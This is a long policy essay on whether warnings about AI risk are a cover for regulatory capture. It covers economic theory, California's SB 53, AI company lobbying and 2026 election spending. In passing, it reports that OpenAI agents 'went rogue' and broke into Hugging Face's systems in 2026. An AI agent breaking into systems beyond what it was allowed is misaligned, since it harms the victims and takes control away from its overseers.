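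His main example was biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models might help people turn dangerous viruses into weapons quickly, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but producing and administering billions of doses took much longer, and millions of people had died by then. His point about the speed of defence is well supported, but his claim about attackers depends on an ability that the 2025 trial did not find in the models of the time.

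Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so that danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights. He ranked the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks second, along with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights might add to the risk only for this second group.

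He nevertheless opposed a ban on American businesses using open-weight models, since the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the tests should be used to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and that this would work only if even China took part. Tests before release can measure a model's knowledge, but not how fast hospitals, software companies or vaccine factories will respond.

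### Software and viruses

The balance between attack and defense may well differ between software and biology, because defenders can change software much faster than they can protect human bodies. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that an AI model can find. If its maintainers have equal access to the model, run it first and repair all 100, an attacker using the same model finds nothing. If they have only an older model that finds 80 of the flaws, an attacker with the newer model can still find the other 20.

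GLM-5.3 has already found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and in widely used VMware and Apache software, according to Axios. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Once a repair is written, copying it to millions of machines costs almost nothing.

But after an AI finds a flaw, a maintainer has to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. If the maintainers in the example fix 95 flaws and leave five, the attacker may need only one of those five. Zhang adds that AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in the systems attackers are most likely to target, while an attacker whose tool fails can try again. He cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

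Old equipment is the hardest part of the problem. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for more openness in cyber defence, but notes that most of the software built into older devices is closed and no longer maintained. AI is making that software easier for outsiders to analyse. If a factory owns a controller whose manufacturer went bankrupt ten years ago, access to AI won't produce an official update, so the owner has to disconnect or replace the machine. Wide access may therefore make well-maintained software safer but neglected software more dangerous, with most of the damage occurring in the years before owners disconnect or replace their old equipment.

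The slow part of the defence takes much longer for a virus. Researchers might use AI to design a vaccine within days, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it, and those waiting for a dose can infect others. Some defences work against many viruses, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks, early detection, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Open models could help more researchers improve these defences, but governments still have to build and pay for most of them in advance, whereas an attacker can choose when to begin.

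People attempting a biological attack also face delays because they need materials, skill and repeated attempts, as the trial's low completion rates suggest. These obstacles may have kept such attacks rare. If a future model removed them for even a small group, defenders with the same model could not respond as quickly.

The difference also affects how long a published model stays dangerous. Once maintainers have used newer models to repair their software, an old hacking model has fewer flaws left to exploit. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would stay dangerous until governments put physical defences in place, by which time copies might have circulated for many years.

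## What is the regulatory capture argument, and does it work?

Amodei's call for compulsory safety tests invites suspicion because Anthropic could pay for them more easily than most of its rivals. Critics describe proposals like his as regulatory capture, and some conclude that the warnings behind them are false. The theory they rely on comes from economists who studied railways, airlines and oil refineries. It explains a good deal about who wants rules but is much less useful for judging whether a danger is real.

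### Why an industry might want rules

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Companies have reason to seek a government's help because it can forbid things, which no company can do. Stigler listed four favours an industry might want: money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

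He thought that industries usually preferred limits on competitors to money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Voters put up with such schemes partly because each person loses so little. The quotas cost each of the roughly 200 million Americans of the time about $25 a year, which is not enough to make most people study oil policy.

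Stigler's third favour fits AI well. He wrote that butter producers wish to suppress margarine. A company that sells access to a closed model has a similar reason to welcome limits on open-weight models, which some of its customers could use instead.

But his evidence was more mixed than his famous sentence suggests. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where trucks threatened the railways less and where the roads were better. The first two findings fit a contest between interest groups, but the third could mean that states were just protecting weak roads. He also found that small firms did better in politics than their size suggested. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and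 the largest only 3.8%. His theory therefore doesn't imply that rules always favour the biggest companies.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

### Baptists and bootleggers

When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed American regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to complain about expensive rules, but he found that some were afraid of losing them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave the laws a respectable public reason. Bootleggers supported them because they made money selling to people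 who could not buy a drink legally.

The two groups don't need to conspire or even like each other, and the Baptists can be honest and right. A bootlegger's profits are not evidence of how much harm alcohol does. Yandle wanted to explain why costly rules survive. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people had become far too quick to diagnose capture. They define it as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who claims that it has happened should therefore:

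- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that someone wanted a rule, or benefits from it, doesn't prove regulatory capture. Nearly every rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a much-quoted letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while its supervision remained "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though scholars have treated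 it as proof that capture happened.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace it. Under "corrosive" capture, companies get rules weakened or removed. They think most recent complaints about capture concern this last kind, and they give preemption, a national law or ruling that overrides state rules, as one of its tools.

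The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss find the evidence incomplete even for the old airline regulator, their best American example. A company may therefore have bent a rule in its favour without leaving enough evidence to meet their test for capture.

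The first requirement is a particular problem for critics of AI safety rules. To show that a licence for frontier models works against the public interest, a critic has to show that the danger is too small to justify it, or that another rule would deal with it better. The critic therefore can't use the charge of capture to prove that the danger is small, because making the charge requires having shown that already.

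### The charge against AI safety

In June 2023, Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's theory to AI in the same essay in which he promised every child a tutor. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might cause a disaster. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept start-ups and open-source projects out. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Fortune, he later expanded on the essay's parallel between AI regulation and Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, on a podcast sponsored by his firm.

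Andreessen demanded that big AI companies not be allowed to form a cartel protected by the government "due to incorrect claims of AI risk", as quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. He could point to the companies' own statements. Altman had just recommended licences for AI systems beyond a certain capability, while saying that he too opposed regulatory capture, as Fortune (2023) reported.

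Calling fears about AI "incorrect" requires its own argument, and Andreessen offered one. He thought it a mistake to expect software to develop a will of its own and turn on people. He also suggested that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger, but that test would also apply to a doctor whom a hospital pays to warn about infections.

Two well-known researchers made similar charges that October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Both men knew the technology far better than most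 politicians, but they also had interests of their own, since Ng ran a fund that backed AI start-ups and Meta was publishing its models' weights.

The charge reached the White House in October 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks had made his career as an investor in technology companies. In August 2026 he warned of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

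The comparison with a queue shows the cost of waiting, which critics often leave out. Suppose a start-up has $3 million in the bank and spends $500,000 a month. If it has to wait eight months for permission to release its only product, it will run out of money after six, even if the permit is free. A large company can sell its older models while it waits.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes a more careful, academic version of the argument in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, August 2025). He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. He presents this as a case for caution, and acknowledges that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules.

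Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Metcalf for three features that make AI prone to capture: it changes fast, the companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who don't understand a model have to ask someone who does, often an employee of a company the rule would affect. Dickinson would therefore rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, which courts can apply to AI without a new agency. His argument resembles Howard's case for regulating use and has the same weakness, which is that courts can compensate fraud victims afterwards but could do little for the victims of an engineered virus.

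### Three different accusations

People who speak of regulatory capture in AI may be accusing AI companies of lying or of favouring rules that suit them, or they may not be accusing anyone.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are insincere | Company leaders privately think the danger is small, and exaggerate it for profit | Internal messages that contradict their public statements |
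| The warnings are sincere, but the proposed rules are self-serving | Among rules that would protect the public equally well, the leaders prefer those that cost their rivals more | A record of supporting burdens on rivals while resisting equally useful burdens on themselves |
| The rules entrench incumbents whatever anyone believes | The rules cost small or open developers more than large closed ones | Compliance costs for firms of different sizes, and the number of new firms and open releases before and after a rule |

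Some evidence counts against the accusation of lying. In a blog post in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. Neither man then had a leading AI company to protect. Still, either could have changed his mind since then and kept repeating the belief after it became profitable.

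Their behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave up sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Critics ask why anyone who feared AI would build it. The usual answer is that somebody else would build it less carefully. A sincere person could believe this, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to run an AI company.

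Sincere people can still prefer rules that suit them, often without noticing. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and co-authors gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge would award. Those who played the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those who played the defendant, even though they were paid for accuracy. The gap was much smaller among people who learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. Heads of AI companies know their side from the start, so they may well consider the monitoring their companies already do essential to safety, and outside inspections of their servers excessive.

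Testing this would require comparing a company's proposals with alternatives that protect the public equally well. In May 2023 OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should not face the strict oversight it wanted for the most powerful systems. That counts only slightly against the charge of regulatory capture, because projects below the threshold posed little threat to OpenAI's business.

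The claim that regulation entrenches incumbents doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and argues that rules can favour incumbents just as if the industry had lobbied for them. This would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody intended it, but it could still drive start-ups out of business.

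### Can a motive make a warning false?

In the 1980s DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits on these chemicals. It hoped to profit from selling the substitutes, which made it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, though people still argue about how far this hope influenced it. But the Baptists, who wanted limits to protect the ozone layer, were right that CFCs were destroying it, as scientists with no substitutes to sell had already found.

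A profit motive does make a company's warning weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. If the company would warn about it 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to about 18%. If profit would make the company warn 90% of the time in either case, the warning isn't evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 10%. The company's motive alone is no reason to lower it further. For that she would need other evidence, such as a good test in which the model turned out to be harmless.

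If the outsider ignores Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic would profit from them, she should also ignore Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, which profit from open models, when they say such models are safe. Interested parties have often denied real dangers, as tobacco companies did for decades. Deregulation can also have its Baptists and bootleggers. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies Yandle's theory to a deregulating American administration and finds that the pattern is universal, though the moral arguments that win vary with who is in power. In AI, the moral arguments for deregulation are freedom to innovate and competition with China.

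An AI company also has reasons not to exaggerate the dangers of AI, since warnings can frighten customers and bring rules that cost it money. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, notes that strong competition can give developers a reason to do less to reduce risks. A company could therefore profit from exaggerating the dangers of AI in general while neglecting those of its own next model.

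Some researchers worry more about that neglect. The 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, as one of the industry's methods. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) almost reverses Andreessen's charge, arguing that companies can use safety evaluations, alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) and even open releases to steer regulators' attention.

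*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by the Dublin AI accountability group AIAL, counted 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about European AI law and three international summits. The count shows how often journalists described such behaviour, but not how often the companies changed a policy, which Carpenter and Moss would require as evidence of capture. The next section looks at whether companies changed particular laws.

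### People with less to gain

The fear of advanced AI is older than the leading companies and is shared by people outside them, which suggests that the companies did not invent it to protect their profits. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a fast machine in time if they had given it the wrong purpose. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has become one of the most prominent advocates of precautions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

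In late 2023 Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey shows that the worry was common well beyond a few chief executives. But only about 15% of the people invited took part, and the survey doesn't measure the danger itself, which nobody has a good method for estimating.

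Independence is a matter of degree. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a safety researcher at a charity may have an indirect link to a leading company. Such links are worth disclosing, but they can't explain Wiener's warning or what hundreds of survey respondents around the world believed.

Some independent experts also have doubts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have long argued that people exaggerate what AI can do, and Kapoor helped write the paper that found too little evidence about the marginal risk of open models. The AI Now Institute distrusts the leading companies as much as Andreessen claims to, but it wants stronger regulation of them. Since even people with little to gain disagree, an outsider can't settle the question by deciding who is honest and who is corrupt. She has to look at evidence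 such as the laboratory trial in biology and the tests of cyberattacks.

### What a fixed cost does to small firms

The claim about entrenchment is easier to examine because much of it is arithmetic. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hire safety staff, pay outside auditors and write reports, and this costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. The table shows that cost as a share of each developer's revenue, with and without an exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million.

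| Yearly revenue | Burden without an exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | None |
| $100 million | 5% | None |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

If each firm would otherwise keep a fifth of its revenue as profit, the smallest would go from a profit of $2 million to a loss of $3 million, while the largest firm's profit would barely change. A rule can have this effect and still be worthwhile. The economist Sam Peltzman made this point about drug approval, as *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is much harder for a small innovator than for an established company. Peltzman also noted that the costs of the 2010 American banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave banking.

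The exemption removes the burden from the firms least able to bear it. But a firm that has just reached $500 million in revenue still pays a share of its revenue 20 times as large as a firm with $10 billion does. It also has a reason to stay small, because if it keeps a fifth of any extra revenue, it has to earn another $25 million to cover the new cost. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in as a firm grows.

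The size of the burden also matters. For a company that spends $1 billion training a frontier model, $5 million of compliance would add only 0.5% to the bill. Fixed costs of this size could hurt small developers behind the frontier, but they aren't why so few companies reach it. Delays, or a licence that officials can refuse, would be much more serious.

A law that applies to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power might at first cover only the largest companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the leading companies as companies, including the models they use only internally, instead of deciding what to regulate model by model.

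### A duty that money can't meet

Suppose the law also requires developers to monitor how people use their models after release and to stop dangerous uses. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this on their own servers, so the new duty might mean a larger team for them. A developer that publishes its weights can't see what happens on other people's machines, as Z.ai and its co-authors acknowledged. Ball says such monitoring is often, though not always, infeasible for developers of open models. More money wouldn't solve the problem, so a large open developer would have to break the law or stop publishing models covered by it.

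An exemption for small firms helps much less here than it does with audits. Take a start-up with $10 million in revenue that sells a tool for tenants, built on weights that a much larger company published. The exemption spares the start-up from monitoring, but the larger company has to comply, so it keeps its next model closed. The start-up must then pay for access to a closed model or fall behind with the old one. If the start-up had published a model of its own, it would have to monitor copies that strangers had downloaded years earlier once its revenue passed $500 million.

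Lawmakers could instead require whoever runs a model on servers for other people to monitor its use. This would cover most users of a model as large as K3 without stopping anyone from publishing it. Developers would then only have to do what they can do before release, such as testing. People who run a model on their own machines would still be unmonitored, and a determined attacker would probably be one of them.

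How serious this gap is depends on the model. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, lawmakers would have a good reason to require monitoring, even though this would keep the model's weights closed and please rivals that already keep theirs closed. For a model whose worst likely use is writing a misleading contract, the same requirement would remove a competitor and protect hardly anyone.

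## Whom have AI companies' lobbying and AI safety laws favoured?

If the leading AI companies use fears about safety to keep competitors out, they should support safety laws, and those laws should cost smaller rivals more than they cost the leaders. The table compares the main cases with both predictions and gives the positions of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A company that isn't listed for a case wasn't necessarily neutral, because companies often leave opposition to trade groups. Several laws apply to models whose training used more than a certain number of operations (individual calculations).

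| Measure | Whom it covers | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Strictest duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed its voluntary code | Meta refused to sign the code |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
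| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws (dropped in 2025) | All states | Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic; OpenAI after the signing | Andreessen Horowitz |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | After amendments, much the same developers as SB 53 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
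| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Developers of the most powerful models | OpenAI | – |
| California SB 813 (2026) | Organisations that assess AI risks | OpenAI, from September 2026 | – |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | AI auditors | OpenAI, from September 2026 | – |

### What the companies supported before 2026

Until 2026 the leading companies mostly fought safety laws. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test the models before release and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had accused big AI companies of wanting such laws. OpenAI argued that the matter belonged with Congress. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" and that he doubted Congress would act, according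 to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because the size limit that protected small firms also exempted smaller models, which he said might prove just as dangerous.

OpenAI had behaved similarly in Europe. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system, TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high-risk" category. A company that asks for a national law while opposing a state bill about to pass can look responsible while giving up little. It may also be sincere, since fifty different sets of state rules would be a nuisance for any company.

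Anthropic fits the first prediction better, but it also narrowed SB 1047. It asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to limit the state's power to punish developers before harm occurred. He accepted several of its changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The EU AI Act may be the best case for the second prediction. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs roughly $14 million on rented Nvidia H100 chips, if they run at 40% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour. The Act sets no minimum revenue for its strictest duties on such models, so they can apply to a fairly small developer, and its exemptions for open models end at 10^25 operations. Meta, which refused to sign the code, was then the best-known American publisher of open weights. But Meta could easily have afforded to comply, and the French start-up Mistral, which also publishes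 weights, did sign.

### What SB 53 asks of smaller developers

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a 2026 exchange on X, writing that the company tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" any company below a certain revenue or training cost, and gave SB 53's limit as $500 million.

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contradicts the word "completely". The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

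| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
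| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state assessments of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Amodei is therefore wrong about frontier developers with lower revenue, but right about every company that stays below 10^26 operations and about the most expensive duties. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, also distinguishes duties for all frontier developers from duties for large ones.

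10^26 operations cost about $140 million at the prices used above. The firms he overlooked can spend this much on one model but earn less than $500 million a year. They include a few well-funded start-ups. Their basic report covers items like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most developers publish anyway. The state can't seek the law's civil penalties from them, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

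SB 53 also spares a start-up that retrains another developer's open model. A slightly altered frontier model still counts as one, because the operations count includes the original training, but the law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to monitor a model after release, which is the duty that would cause open developers the most difficulty. They have to report the incidents they discover, and large ones have to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they remain free to publish their models. When Newsom signed the law, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs warned that it risked squeezing out start-ups. There is little in the text to support that fear at the present thresholds.

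The thresholds could become a problem as computing gets cheaper and more firms reach 10^26 operations. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" continues to mean a well-resourced company, but legislators can ignore the advice. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would help researchers and smaller developers, but only if the state funds it.

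Advocacy groups proposed SB 53, not the leading AI companies. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. The law also costs the leading companies little. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.01% of a year's sales. A law this mild does little to keep out new competitors, and it may not protect the public well either.

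### OpenAI's change of mind

A letter that OpenAI sent Newsom in August 2025, the month before he signed SB 53, is better evidence of self-interest. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules once it had signed a similar framework, such as the EU's code, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to federal testing, so under this proposal it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. But Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, which doesn't fit a plan to burden them.

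California gave OpenAI much less than it wanted. SB 53 lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates the state law.

OpenAI did not support California's SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but later backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards.

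On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the announcement to the agents that had gone rogue. Newsom signed two of the four bills that week. According to the opinion blog AI Central, those two bills created the first state framework for independent AI audits.

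Critics saw a new attempt to exclude competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the monitoring OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" around established firms, because start-ups would have to pay for extra staff, technology and committees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Kimura also said the protections might be necessary. His objection would apply to start-ups only if the state extended the new duties to companies below $500 million. Lehane wants national rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and says these rules should not become a way to restrict open weights.

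The companies most likely to lose from OpenAI's proposals are therefore its large rivals, especially any that monitor their models less. OpenAI had already begun monitoring everything Astra did and testing its alignment before wider internal use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI's plan would require other frontier developers to monitor their models and test their alignment too. OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it has a commercial reason to want competitors to bear similar costs. But a company that had learned from a serious accident might make the same proposals. One of them, a duty to notify victims when a model breaks into their systems, would have applied to OpenAI itself in July.

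### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

AI companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports candidates who want fast AI development and a single set of national rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

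A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a linked non-profit, Public First Action, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

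The figures below come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. CNBC calculated the spending on federal candidates from official filings up to 20 October.

| Side | Primaries | General election | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $26 million | About $8 million | About $34 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

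CNBC's total was $78.5 million, about $5 million more than the sum of these figures. None of this includes spending on state elections, for which Meta set up its own committees in 2025.

The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York that included Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him. Jobs and Democracy, a committee that CNBC describes as backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, 35% to 39%. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, yet its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the campaign against Bores. Brockman's donations don't commit the company. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that he backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

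Leading the Future still had $34 million before the general election (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026), but it spent little on close races. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026), including several whom Public First had supported (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Republicans generally did badly that year, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI money.

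Election results are also a poor measure of influence. A legislator who sees a colleague face an $8 million campaign may decide not to write an AI bill, and no record would show it. This would favour Leading the Future, since opponents of regulation succeed whenever nobody introduces a bill.

### How companies influence policy

Researchers have also looked for forms of influence less visible than campaign money. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts. Besides agenda-setting, the experts often named advocacy such as lobbying (13 of them), the capture of academic research (ten) and the management of information that reaches officials (nine). The experts' impressions help show where to look, but they can't establish how often a company changed a rule.

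*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, describes how companies use their safety work to steer officials towards voluntary standards. OpenAI's 2025 letter is a good example, since it proposed that signing a voluntary code should satisfy a binding state law. The paper doesn't measure how often companies use this tactic.

Companies might also overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, a tactic called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses.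 Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, not significantly more than for other groups.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. However, they counted citations, not changes to rules, and a company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite sources in public comments. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to their trade associations. Companies including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft also lobby Washington directly, and spent a total of $50 million doing so between January and September 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

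### Attempts to override the states

The largest companies have put much of their effort into preempting state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to override state AI laws. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on such laws. According to CNA, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" because states would lose the ability to act while Congress had no plan of its own. He asked for a national law requiring developers to disclose how they tested their models. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

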